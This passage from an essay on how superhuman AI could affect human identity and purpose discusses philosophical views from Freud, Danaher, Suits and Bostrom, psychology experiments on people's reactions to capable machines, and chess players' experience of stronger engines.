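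That calculation assumes that a delay is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive, but the panel's answers suggest that a delay is less likely if TED-AI is close. Four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month, and the other four gave 55–70%. The forecasters who expected TED-AI soonest tended to give the lower estimates, because governments would have less time to act. Oscar agrees that later dates would make pacing more likely overall, although faster and more frightening progress could also push governments to act. If the panel is right, deliberate delay is least likely when AI is on course to surpass people in 2027, so the possibility of delay lowers the chance of that happening by less than the average delay suggests.

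## Arguments over what people would lose

Even if superhuman AI made everyone richer and healthier, people might feel that they had lost something important. Louis Rosenberg, a technologist who has spent his career building tools to extend human abilities, predicts in an essay for Big Think that people will face an identity crisis once AI outmatches them in reasoning, planning and creativity. He expects this to be AI's largest effect, greater than the upheaval in the job market. He imagines standing alone in an elevator with his phone and knowing that it is smarter than he is.

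Rosenberg worries about people's habits as well as their pride. Assistants built into glasses and earbuds would pick up whatever their owners see and hear, and offer advice before anyone asked. This would feel like a superpower at first. Then people would notice that the advice was better than their own ideas, and many would stop trying to think for themselves. He doubts that readers who expect to resist will manage to, because he once followed his GPS to the end of a dark alley even though things didn't look right.

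Rosenberg's evidence is mostly introspection. When he asked other AI professionals whether they were mentally prepared for superintelligence, they shrugged and talked about jobs, misinformation and cures for diseases. He concludes that they have never really considered the question, but they may have considered it and found it less upsetting than he does.

### A fourth blow to human pride

The idea that knowledge can hurt humanity's pride goes back at least to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, first published in 1917, Freud (1920) argued that science had injured humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans are animals. Freud then used psychoanalysis to argue that much of the mind works outside a person's awareness, so that the conscious self "is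 not master in its own house". He considered this last injury the most painful.

Freud dated the first blow to when people generally accepted Copernicus's view, not to when Greek astronomers proposed it many centuries earlier. By the same reasoning, the blow from AI will come when most people believe that machines think better than they do, which may not be when it becomes true. Freud also thought that children see no gulf between themselves and animals, and learn to feel superior only as they grow up. Children who grow up with AI that outthinks their parents may never take pride in human intelligence, so they would have less to lose.

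Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, argue that AI is now delivering a fourth blow, which they call cognitive decentering. It removes humans from their assumed place at the top of the scale of intelligence, whether or not the machines are conscious. They expect people to protect a flattering picture of humanity in two ways. Some will dismiss AI as a mere tool that doesn't really understand anything, and others will imagine it as a rival that wants to take over.

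This diagnosis is hasty, because Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk that AI takes power rests on claims about how such systems might behave. His pride has no bearing on whether those claims are true. Freud's essay has the same weakness, since he used the three blows to explain why people rejected his theory.

Cambria and colleagues also take some comfort from history, because societies at first resisted the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin but later absorbed them. The comparison is weakest on practical effects. A farmer who learned that the Earth goes round the sun still had the same fields to plough, and everyone still needed the grain, whereas AI could change what other people need from the farmer as well as what the farmer believes. Cambria and colleagues recognise this difference. They call the earlier wounds "primarily epistemic", meaning that they altered beliefs, and say that the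 one from AI also has practical consequences. It also isn't clear that moving the Earth was a demotion, since medieval Christians placed hell at its centre and heaven beyond the stars.

If so, recovery from the earlier blows is poor evidence that people will recover from this one. People can get used to a new belief on their own, but people who are no longer needed also depend on employers, schools and governments to change. A closer precedent may be handloom weaving, a trade that machines took over. Many weavers never regained their income or standing, although their children could learn other trades. Learning another trade would help much less if AI were better at all of those too.

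### Five losses that people confuse

An "identity crisis" can cover several losses, and each could happen without the rest:

| Loss | What people would no longer have | How it could happen by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The position of best thinkers known | An AI outthinks everyone but never leaves the laboratory |
| Usefulness | Something to offer that others need | A machine no cleverer than a clerk does the clerk's job for less |
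| Achievement | Difficult results they can take credit for | A driver keeps the job, but software plans every route |
| Understanding | A grasp of why things are as they are | An AI proves a theorem and nobody can follow the proof |
| Authority | The final say over their own decisions | Someone follows an app's advice without thinking about it |

Only the loss of rank requires AI to overtake the best human thinkers. The other losses depend on how a machine compares with a particular person, what it costs and how people choose to use it, so they could come years before or after the milestones forecasters try to date.

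The argument about rank starts from positional goods, such as gold medals, which are valuable only because of where they place someone relative to others. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, mention goods that depend on being the best at something, "perhaps as a species, rather than individually". If humans are the best thinkers known, every human shares that distinction, even those who struggle with arithmetic. AI that surpassed human thinking would take it from all of them at once. Money could not directly make up for the loss, because only one kind of thinker can be first.

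The best reply is that people who lose first place can still do everything they could do before, and they have never minded much that cheetahs run faster and cranes lift more. However, few people based their idea of humanity on running or lifting. Freud observed that people set themselves apart from animals partly by denying that animals could reason. Losing first place should therefore hurt people more if more of their self-image rests on thinking. Psychologists have begun to test this in experiments.

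Losing usefulness would hurt in a different way. Many people want to make a difference, in the sense that something would have gone worse without them. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "severance problem" for the danger that automation will cut the connection between people's effort and improvements in the world. Leech and colleagues point out that keeping machines out of certain activities would only partly help, because people would know that a machine could replace them. A teacher whose job the law protected from AI might still suspect that the pupils would learn more from an AI.

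One reply is that people need one another as particular individuals. A child who has a nightmare wants a parent, not a stranger who is better at comforting children. Rosenberg sees a threat even to close relationships, since someone who receives a thoughtful anniversary present may wonder whether AI chose it and supplied the words that came with it. But that suspicion hurts only because people still want the thought to come from their husband or wife, so it is also a sign that they still need each other. This reply is much less reassuring for people who live alone or who felt needed mainly at work.

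### Achievement at work

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give the most careful account of what people could lose at work while keeping their jobs. They describe four things that affect how great an achievement is, and argue that automation can weaken three of them:

| What counts towards an achievement | What automation can do to it |
|---|---|
| The value of the result | Moves people to supporting tasks that matter less |
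| The person's part in causing it, apart from luck | Gives that part to the machine |
| What it cost the person in effort, time or training | Lowers the cost, which is usually the reason for automating |
| Whether the person chose to do it | Has little direct effect |

Luck matters because a lottery winner has done almost nothing to earn the money. Effort includes past preparation as well as strain on the day. A professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but has trained for years to get to that point.

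People who keep their jobs may work with machines in several ways, some of which leave the workers much more credit than others. Engineers who design a car and let robots build it keep the creative part. Mechanics who repair the robots are like a band's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform in it. In the worst case, an algorithm designs the car and people carry out its instructions. Danaher and Nyholm compare this with warehouse workers who dare not leave the route that software has planned for them.

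Even people who supervise an AI can lose credit for the result. The programmers who built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not claim its best moves as their own, because the program had worked them out itself. The human researchers in *AI 2027* can claim even less credit, because the ideas they suggest are ones their AIs tested weeks earlier.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this argument shows only that some achievements will disappear, not that there will be fewer overall. Automation can also spread achievement to more people or replace one kind with another. Someone who never learned to program, for example, might use AI to make a game they had imagined for years. Scripter also finds it odd to mourn the lost achievements of warehouse workers and delivery drivers. He thinks the main problem with taking orders from an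 algorithm is the loss of autonomy.

Scripter is right about AI that does some tasks well and others badly, because people can move to the tasks it does badly. His reply is much weaker for AI that beats experts at almost everything. A person could still take up a new task, but the AI could do that better too, so the person's contribution would be optional from the start.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest making up for lost achievement with other things that give work meaning, such as friendship among colleagues, new skills and more freedom in how to do the job. They acknowledge that good morale is little comfort to someone whose whole job is stapling paper together, and that a highly automated workplace has fewer colleagues to befriend. For the longer term, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) advises against despair and recommends a "ludic life", meaning one built around games.

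### Games as chosen difficulty

Danaher took this idea from *The Grasshopper* (Suits 2014), a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978. In it, Bernard Suits retells Aesop's fable of the ant who works all summer and the grasshopper who plays, and takes the grasshopper's side. On this view, work means giving up something good to get something better, such as giving up leisure in order to survive. A sensible person wants to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, so the ideal is a world where nobody has to work.

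Suits thought that games would be what remained. In the passages collected in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition has four parts:

- There is a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
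- The player uses only the means that the rules allow.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole, in favour of less efficient ones.
- The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, which Suits calls the lusory attitude.

A machine that reaches the goal faster does not spoil a game of this kind, because the player has already turned down faster ways of reaching it. A New Statesman (2019) article describes Suits's utopia, where people can have a beautiful house or a complete understanding of the universe by snapping their fingers. After a while they go back to carpentry and bricklaying because these require skill. Science could become a game too, if people chose to work out for themselves what they could look up.

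In an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Danaher draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka to argue that a life of games allows a distinct kind of flourishing. Hurka holds that doing something difficult can be good in itself, whatever it produces. But Danaher and Nyholm say that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and the difficulty in Suits's games is arbitrary.

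Both claims can be true if it matters who needs the result. A surgeon who chose to operate with one hand would deserve blame because the patient needs the operation to succeed, but a climber who turns down a helicopter deserves credit because no one else needs the climber to reach the summit. Choosing to do something the hard way can therefore preserve achievement only where a worse result harms no one else. That leaves room for sport and building one's own shed, but very little for medicine, where many people have found their proudest achievements.

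Suits himself doubted that people would be satisfied. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of the utopia's downfall. Its citizens decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living, so they persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those computers produce. They ban the computers, and in time they forget that carpentry was a game. Deborah Vossen, writing in Research Outreach (2020), presents this as a choice between oblivion and delusion for people who cannot bear to be useless.

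The philosopher Christopher Yorke raises another objection, which Danaher describes on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). A utopia can motivate people only if they have some idea of how to reach it from the present, and Yorke thinks Suits's vision gives them none. Danaher accepts that nothing of value depends on winning in Suits's utopia. Players may mind this less than philosophers do, since people already put a great deal of effort into card games that nobody plays for money.

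### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to popularise fears of superintelligence, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what life would be like if everything went well. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and Bostrom thinks people could adapt through an education that prepares them for leisure, with more time for art, nature, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, even effort for one's own benefit is pointless. For example, tiny robots could keep a body fit during sleep, and a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain.

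Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy depends on what a person demands of a worthwhile life. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, arranges the answers by strictness in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*:

| What the person demands | What Bostrom offers |
|---|---|
| To feel happy | Safe, artificially produced bliss of endless variety |
| More than produced feelings | Appreciating great art and scientific truths |
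| Excitement and a real chance of failure | Sports and games, such as climbing Everest without a machine's help |
| To make a difference to someone | One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest |
| A difference that nobody set up for the purpose | Religious ritual, or honouring a dead grandmother's wishes |
| A unique contribution to many living people | Perhaps nothing |

Alexander finds the pledge gimmicky, and it does seem to create a need in order to meet it. He also points out that most people alive today manage without making a unique contribution to the world. Someone who insists on the last row is therefore asking for something most people have never had. But the objection does not apply to the row about making a difference to someone, because ordinary people often do that by raising a child or caring for a sick neighbour.

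A deeper disagreement is whether a meaningful life has to produce anything good. According to a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, it does, so life in deep utopia would lack something essential to meaning. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough, and that people in utopia would have better opportunities for this than anyone has now. Hammerton considers this a plausible theory but notes that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning.

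Bostrom's theory is hard to accept in a world with unmet needs, where someone who admired kindness but never helped anybody would seem to have misunderstood it. In deep utopia, nobody would suffer for lack of that person's help, so admiring kindness would not be an excuse for inaction. Our low opinion of mere spectators may therefore come from circumstances that utopia would remove.

Deep redundancy also requires much more than AI that thinks better than people. Such an AI could exist in 2027 while people still had to exercise, study and look after their parents. In the first years people would face shallow redundancy at most, and even that would depend on how quickly employers adopted the AI. Bostrom thinks deep redundancy is still worth studying because it shows which of our values depend on our being needed.

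### Understanding and authority

People could stop understanding the world even if they had everything they wanted. Leech and colleagues fear that AI will make society opaque, because a company or government department could use a system that nobody can explain to decide whether someone gets a loan or a job. The person affected would be given no reasons that they could challenge. In science, an AI could supply correct theories that no human can understand.

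An obvious answer is that most people already depend on knowledge they don't have. Few passengers could explain why an aeroplane stays up, and an AI might explain it to them better than any engineer has. Leech and colleagues add that AI could help people understand their own minds. This is a good answer as long as there are explanations people can understand. But aeroplane passengers rely on engineers who do understand and can argue with one another about a fault. If only machines understood something important, people would have no independent way to check the machines' claims about it.

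Rosenberg's earbuds threaten people's authority over their own lives. Cambria and colleagues describe a gradual process in which people rely more on AI's judgement, practise their own less, and then have better reason to rely on AI as their skills decline. Each step can be sensible. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) describes a similar temptation for humanity as a whole, which he calls the "lure of surrender". He imagines someone arguing that people have governed the world badly, so it would be selfish to stand in the way of a better intelligence and a relief to hand over the responsibility.

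Stewart thinks people should refuse because only creatures with a nervous system can feel pain and love, and so fully understand what their actions do to others. He asserts that nobody will ever build a machine that feels, but that is an open question and so a poor basis for human authority. A sounder reason is that adults are generally entitled to run their own lives, even when a friend can see that they are choosing badly. That would hold even if machines felt everything that people do. But it applies more strongly to choosing whom to marry than to treating a patient or judging a defendant, where a mistake harms someone else.

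A prime minister can listen to better-informed advisers without giving up authority, provided that the prime minister sets the aims and can dismiss an adviser who gives bad advice. Both conditions are harder to meet with the assistant Rosenberg describes. It anticipates what its owner wants before the owner has thought about it, and the owner may be unable to tell its bad advice from advice that is too clever to understand.

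### The case that little of worth is lost

Nearly everyone already lives among people who think better than they do. Most people are not demoralised by the existence of physicists whose work they will never understand. For them, AI would add to the many minds that already outthink them. Only a few people at the very top would be outmatched for the first time.

One reply is that a gifted human is still one of us. People who had no part in the moon landing could say that "we" had reached the moon. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, for whom AlphaGo's victory, by contrast, "did not feel like a win for humanity." But humans built AlphaGo, and some people may come to regard AI as a human accomplishment or even a descendant. Stewart points out that AI learned from human writing much as the Beatles learned from earlier composers. People have changed whom they count as "we" before,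 but nobody knows whether they will come to include AI.

A more practical reply is that a company can run millions of copies of a brilliant AI, whereas brilliant people are rare and can each be in only one place at a time, so they leave most of the world's work to others. People may have found it easy to live among better thinkers partly because there were never enough of them to make everyone else unnecessary.

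Others argue that human worth never depended on intelligence. Most people think a newborn baby or someone with advanced dementia has the same basic rights as a Nobel Prize winner. Cambria and colleagues also hold that dignity does not require superior intelligence, and base it on the capacity to understand oneself and respond ethically to others. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks human lives would matter less once machines were more intelligent. It does less to protect self-respect, because people can keep all their rights and still lose something important to them, as a pianist does after injuring a hand.

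The argument also challenges how people treat animals, which they have often justified by pointing to human reason. If greater intelligence would not give AI the right to rule people, it is hard to see why it gives people the right to treat animals however they like.

Sport is the most familiar evidence that people can go on caring about activities that machines do better. Leech and colleagues note that chess between humans draws an audience many thousands of times larger than chess between machines. They compare this with a wealthy family that could hire a chef but prefers to cook its own dinner. Spectators want to see people struggle, so a better machine is no substitute. That reason does not apply to patients or airline passengers, who do not want to watch a doctor or pilot struggle.

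Alexander doubts that sport would survive a perfect understanding of the human body. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has hidden talent or whether a new training method will work. If a computer could always correctly predict, from an athlete's genes and training plan, how much that person would lift in two years, the contest would be about who missed the fewest training sessions. Team games would be harder to predict. Sport may therefore need some ignorance as well as rules, and people might have to agree to leave certain questions unanswered.

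In his "heads in the sand" remark, Turing said that intellectual people are the most reluctant to accept thinking machines. This raises a doubt about everyone who writes on this subject, including Rosenberg, Danaher and Bostrom. All three have made their living by thinking, so they may be describing a loss that would fall unusually hard on people like themselves.

That would not make their arguments wrong, just as wounded pride would not have made Freud's critics wrong. People who build or sell AI have the opposite motive, since they would like to believe that nothing valuable will disappear. But Turing's remark is a good reason not to assume that everyone else feels as philosophers and programmers do. A nurse who is proud of being patient, or a bricklayer who is proud of a straight wall, might be much less distressed by the news that machines think better.

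## Experiments on people compared with capable machines

Psychologists have begun to test how people react when machines match or beat human abilities. Much of this work starts from social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and define those groups by contrast with others. Humanity can be such a group, with animals or machines as the contrast. People feel a discomfort that psychologists call distinctiveness threat when another group seems to be acquiring what made their own group special.

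Members of a threatened group can sometimes join the rival group or compete to regain their position. But people can't stop being human, and competing with a computer at arithmetic is hopeless, so they are more likely to defend themselves by changing how they think. They might change which traits they consider important to being human, for instance by deciding that love matters more than they used to believe. They might devalue the rival, for instance by dismissing its poems as mere imitation. They might also feel closer to people they used to see as outsiders. Experimenters have found all three reactions, but their results on the third conflict.

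### Redefining what makes people human

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in the question when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people who discussed the news soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. To find out whether this was a defence, they listed ten human attributes that AI shares, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

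In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The result was the same in a later experiment, when the researchers simply told people that AI was improving. Santoro and Monin tested nearly 5,000 people across four experiments, so the shift is unlikely to be a fluke. However, the experiments measured only what people thought just after hearing about AI.

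They had also expected people who read about AI to think less of the shared attributes, but people raised their opinion of love and humour without lowering their opinion of logic. So the defence protects people less than it could, because someone who still thinks reasoning is essential to being human still has something to lose when a machine reasons better.

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020) reports a preliminary study in which an AI's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants who were prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined than others to see attributes such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something in which humans are superior. In a fourth study, the feeling that humans had lost their distinctiveness in rationality led people to value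 the other attributes more.

In both sets of experiments, people turned to qualities they thought AI couldn't match, but AI may come to match them. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. The list of distinctively human attributes included humour and personality, which many users may now see in a chatbot. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will keep finding new distinctions or get used to AI's advances and no longer feel the need to find them.

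*AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people who dealt with machines that had social and emotional skills credited them with a humanlike mind. These participants then judged real people, particularly employees, to be less human, and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities incompatible with being human, because people then noticed the contrast. If this holds for more capable systems, a warm, chatty AI could do more harm to how people see one another than a cold one that outthinks everybody.

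### Devaluing the machine's work

Researchers can test whether people devalue AI's work by presenting identical work under different labels. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises four such experiments by Millet and colleagues (2023). One used music, with 206 participants in the Netherlands. In the UK, two used paintings (298 and 404 participants) and one used art posters (800). People felt less awe at art labelled as AI-made and, where the researchers asked about creativity, rated it as less creative. In the poster experiment, they were also less willing to buy it.

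The bias was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative. That is what one would expect from a defence, since these people have the most to lose. But they may simply care who made a picture, as a collector does who would pay far less for a perfect copy than for the original. Nobody would call the collector defensive. Either way, the bias depends on the label, because people are generally bad at telling AI's creative work from human work without one, according to research cited by Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*

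People's behaviour does not always match their ratings. Nikolova and colleagues also describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), who gave 654 Americans the same GPT-4 short story and told some of them that a human had written it. Those who thought ChatGPT was the author found the story less authentic and less creative, but they spent as long reading it as the others and were willing to pay as much to read the ending. The payment was real, whereas Millet's participants only imagined buying a poster, so the bias may reduce demand for AI work less than it lowers people's opinions of it.

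Reich and Teeny (2025) found in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* that people became more confident in their own creative ability after seeing work they believed AI had made than after seeing work they attributed to another person. Kellogg Insight's *Knock Knock. Who's There?* (2025) explains that people commonly believe AI is less creative than humans, so they compare themselves favorably with it. Anyone who stopped believing this would lose that added confidence and might feel worse after seeing AI's work.

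### Closing ranks or turning on outsiders

A shared rival could bring people together. Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs, but compared with a robot they have a lot in common, such as being made of flesh and blood. Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested this idea in six studies with a total of 3,312 people (*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, 2020).

In the first study, with 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced against other human groups. The correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.25, and don't show that one attitude caused the other. For the second study, the researchers wrote two news articles. One described robots taking more and more human jobs, and the other dismissed this as a fad. They then asked 323 people which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another religion, they would refuse to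 live near. Those who had read the first article rejected 0.38 groups on average, and the others rejected 0.59.

The gap between the two groups' averages was 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the rise of robots would be the more tolerant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). No group read a neutral article, so reading that robots were a fad may have made people less tolerant, rather than reading about their rise making people more tolerant.

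Jackson and colleagues addressed that problem in a third study by merely making robots more noticeable on a questionnaire. People still became more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or family members. In an economic simulation, reminders of robots made people share wages more equally between their own group and others. Jackson and colleagues traced the effect in the last two studies to a stronger feeling of belonging to humanity.

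Other researchers have found the opposite. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* reports on 12 studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, in which people who resisted automation also tended to dislike immigrants. In an experiment described in Esade's *The invisible shift*, people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrants should be the first to lose theirs. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) used data on 27,901 people from a 2017 European survey and found that those who saw robots as more of a threat scored lower on a measure of donations.

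These results may differ because the researchers brought different threats to mind. People who think about robots in general may notice what all humans share, while people who imagine losing a job may see other workers as competitors for the remaining jobs. This would explain the experiment with immigrants, but it doesn't fit all the evidence, since Jackson's own article was about robots taking jobs. For now, it would be unwise to count on AI to unite people, particularly if it arrives with layoffs.

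### Losing a job to a robot or a person

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that whether people mind losing a job to a robot more than to a person depends on whose job it is. The paper reports 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In a typical scenario, a company needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots.

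*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people who imagined watching other staff be replaced wanted the replacements to be human, compared with 40% of those who imagined being one of the staff. People felt more sadness, anger and frustration when others were replaced by robots than by other workers, but less when they themselves were replaced by robots.

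Granulo and colleagues explain that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people. Someone who loses a job to a new colleague may conclude that the colleague is better, whereas losing it to a robot reflects less on the person's talent. Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the pattern also appeared in people who had recently become unemployed. Being replaced by a person also hurt less if that person relied on technology such as AI.

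Participants saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements. Most still preferred to lose their own jobs to a robot, because the injury to self-respect from being replaced by a person usually outweighed this worry, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019). This preference could change if AI could do almost every other job too, because people would have less reason to expect new work.

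This experiment gives the best reason of any here to think that people might take the loss of first place calmly. But that reason holds only if people keep seeing machines as too different to compare themselves with. Reich and Teeny's participants apparently did compare themselves with AI, and felt more confident only because they expected to be better. If people come to compare themselves with AI as they do with colleagues, losing to it could hurt as much as losing to a colleague.

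### Motivation and ownership

Many more people will work with AI than lose a job to it in the near future, and working with it may change how they feel about what they make. In 2026, Carson and colleagues ran three studies of creative work with a total of 651 people in the US and the UK. They asked each person to recall one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate both. Most of the works were pieces of writing or visual art, and few people had been paid for them. In the second study, 250 people in the UK gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

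| What people rated | Work made alone | Work made with AI | Effect size (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 | 0.88 |
| How much love the work contains | 5.60 | 3.92 | 0.83 |
| How far the work expresses who they are | 5.43 | 4.15 | 0.70 |
| Positive emotions | 5.47 | 4.56 | 0.66 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 | 0.41 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, such as to learn or to express oneself. The effect size dz is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.88 means about four in five people felt more authentic working alone. In the two American studies the gap was smaller but still clear, at 0.69 and 0.53. Guilt rose, but from a very low level, so these people were hardly in distress.

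The weakness is that people chose when to use AI. They may have turned to it for projects they cared less about, such as a birthday card for a colleague, and would have felt less attached to those projects even without AI. In the second study, 59 people recalled a craft or hobby project they had made alone and only 25 recalled one they had made with AI, which is some sign of this. How much of the work AI had done was also only weakly related to how authentic people felt (r = −0.13). Carson and colleagues suspect that any use of AI reduces the feeling of authenticity, but a low opinion of AI-assisted work would produce the same result.

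Carson and colleagues also checked whether people just value whatever takes them more effort. Allowing for effort removed the gap in intrinsic motivation but not the one in authenticity. They think love explains much of the remaining gap, and it accounted for about 55% of the authenticity gap in their statistical model. To test this directly, they encouraged some people to think about their passion for a work and others to think about the dull parts, but the two groups' ratings of love hardly differed (5.97 against 5.64). The experiment therefore couldn't show whether love causes the feeling of authenticity, and the two may only be correlated.

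Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Carson and colleagues, followed motivation over time and found that after using AI, people lost more intrinsic motivation and became more bored than people who had relied on their own effort. Carson and colleagues also cite several studies in which people felt less ownership of work they had made with AI. In one of these, He (2026) found that experts lost more of their sense of ownership and control than novices did. This fits Turing's suspicion that thinking machines would most trouble people who took pride in thinking.

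Nikolova and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether AI makes work feel pointless. They asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone judged the same three slogans, but the researchers told a randomly chosen group that a marketing professional had written them and told the rest that AI software had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own.

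People who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, about a third the size of the effects Jackson's articles had on prejudice. The AI label affected their behavior more. Roughly a quarter of participants suggested a slogan, and the label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. Most of that drop came from the Dutch sample.

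Abel and Johnson's experiment gave the opposite result for effort. Some participants then copied text for a minute, and those who thought AI had written the story copied about 19% more words. Unlike writing a slogan, copying takes persistence rather than ideas, so AI might discourage people from offering ideas without reducing their effort on routine tasks. This is still a guess, because there are only these two experiments to compare.

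How a company divides the work may matter more than whether it uses AI. Nikolova and colleagues describe three experiments by Zhang and Amos (2026), with 157, 166 and 379 people, which compared an artist working alone with one who writes instructions for an AI and one who corrects what the AI has made. Participants judged both kinds of work with AI to be less meaningful, mainly because they saw less freedom and less use for skill in them. In an earlier experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), participants found jobs more meaningful when the worker took part in the decisions and remained accountable for them. Both studies asked people to judge imaginary jobs, but the findings fit the philosophers' argument that some roles alongside a machine leave a worker much more credit than others.

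### Machines that do the job better

Hardly any of these experiments compared people with a machine that was plainly better than they were. A doctoral project by Grundke came closer. It studied how people feel about working with a machine that outperforms humans at job-relevant tasks. In a laboratory, 104 people interacted with a robot called NAO, and another 589 interacted with a simulated AI online. Participants felt that their status was threatened, but contrary to Grundke's expectation, those who felt this more strongly were also more willing to interact with the machine. A machine good enough to threaten someone's status is probably also good enough to be useful, so people may keep relying on an AI even if they feel threatened by it.

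Even this was a brief encounter with one machine doing particular tasks. Most of the other participants read an article, looked at a label or imagined a scenario, often in short online sessions, and other people still needed their work afterwards. Nikolova and colleagues collected their data in early 2025, and the experiments by Santoro and Monin and by Granulo and colleagues are older. Participants who thought of AI as a clumsy imitator had little reason to feel threatened. Their reactions might be much stronger if they believed that AI was better at nearly everything, or weaker if they had grown used to it.

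First reactions can fade. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), 444 professionals did realistic writing tasks, and those with access to ChatGPT were more satisfied with their jobs. Two weeks later, the difference had disappeared. Large surveys of workers have found little connection between a job's exposure to AI and how satisfied people are with their work or their lives. But in early 2026, generative AI accounted for only 5.2% of working hours in the US, so most of those workers had not yet encountered a machine that does their job better than they do.

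## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines pulled ahead

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years, Go players for ten, and research mathematicians for a few months. Unlike most of the people in the experiments, they had built careers on being good at something before a machine did it better. Researchers have studied the effect on Go in detail, but the evidence on mathematicians is mostly what some of them have said in public.

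### Chess

World chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, then lost a six-game rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. He asked for a third match, but IBM retired the machine. Kasparov continued to make his living as a chess player and stayed at the top of the human rating list until he retired from professional play in 2005.

A year after the match, Kasparov tried out "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game, as a way for people to stay useful. He drew the first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Because both players had a machine checking every line, his skill at calculation no longer gave him an edge. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters with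 their own computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at managing the machines.

Partnerships between people and chess programs worked because the programs calculated tactics almost perfectly but misjudged long-term plans, which a person could correct. As the programs got better at planning, people who overruled them increasingly made the play worse, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing. The partnerships' advantage lasted perhaps fifteen years, which suggests that people working with AI may not always outdo AI alone. Chess may be an unusually bad case for the human partner, though, because nobody has to tell a chess program what counts as winning, while in most jobs someone still has to decide what result is wanted.

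Chess has thrived. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, after a surge that began with the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Not every account belongs to an active player, and nobody knows how popular chess would be if machines had stayed weak. But machines have not put people off, and they have made the game easier to follow, because a beginner watching online can see at once from the computer's evaluation that a champion has blundered. Organisers now have to guard against cheating, because any phone can beat the world champion. They search players at tournaments, and websites close the accounts of people who secretly take a program's advice.

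### Go

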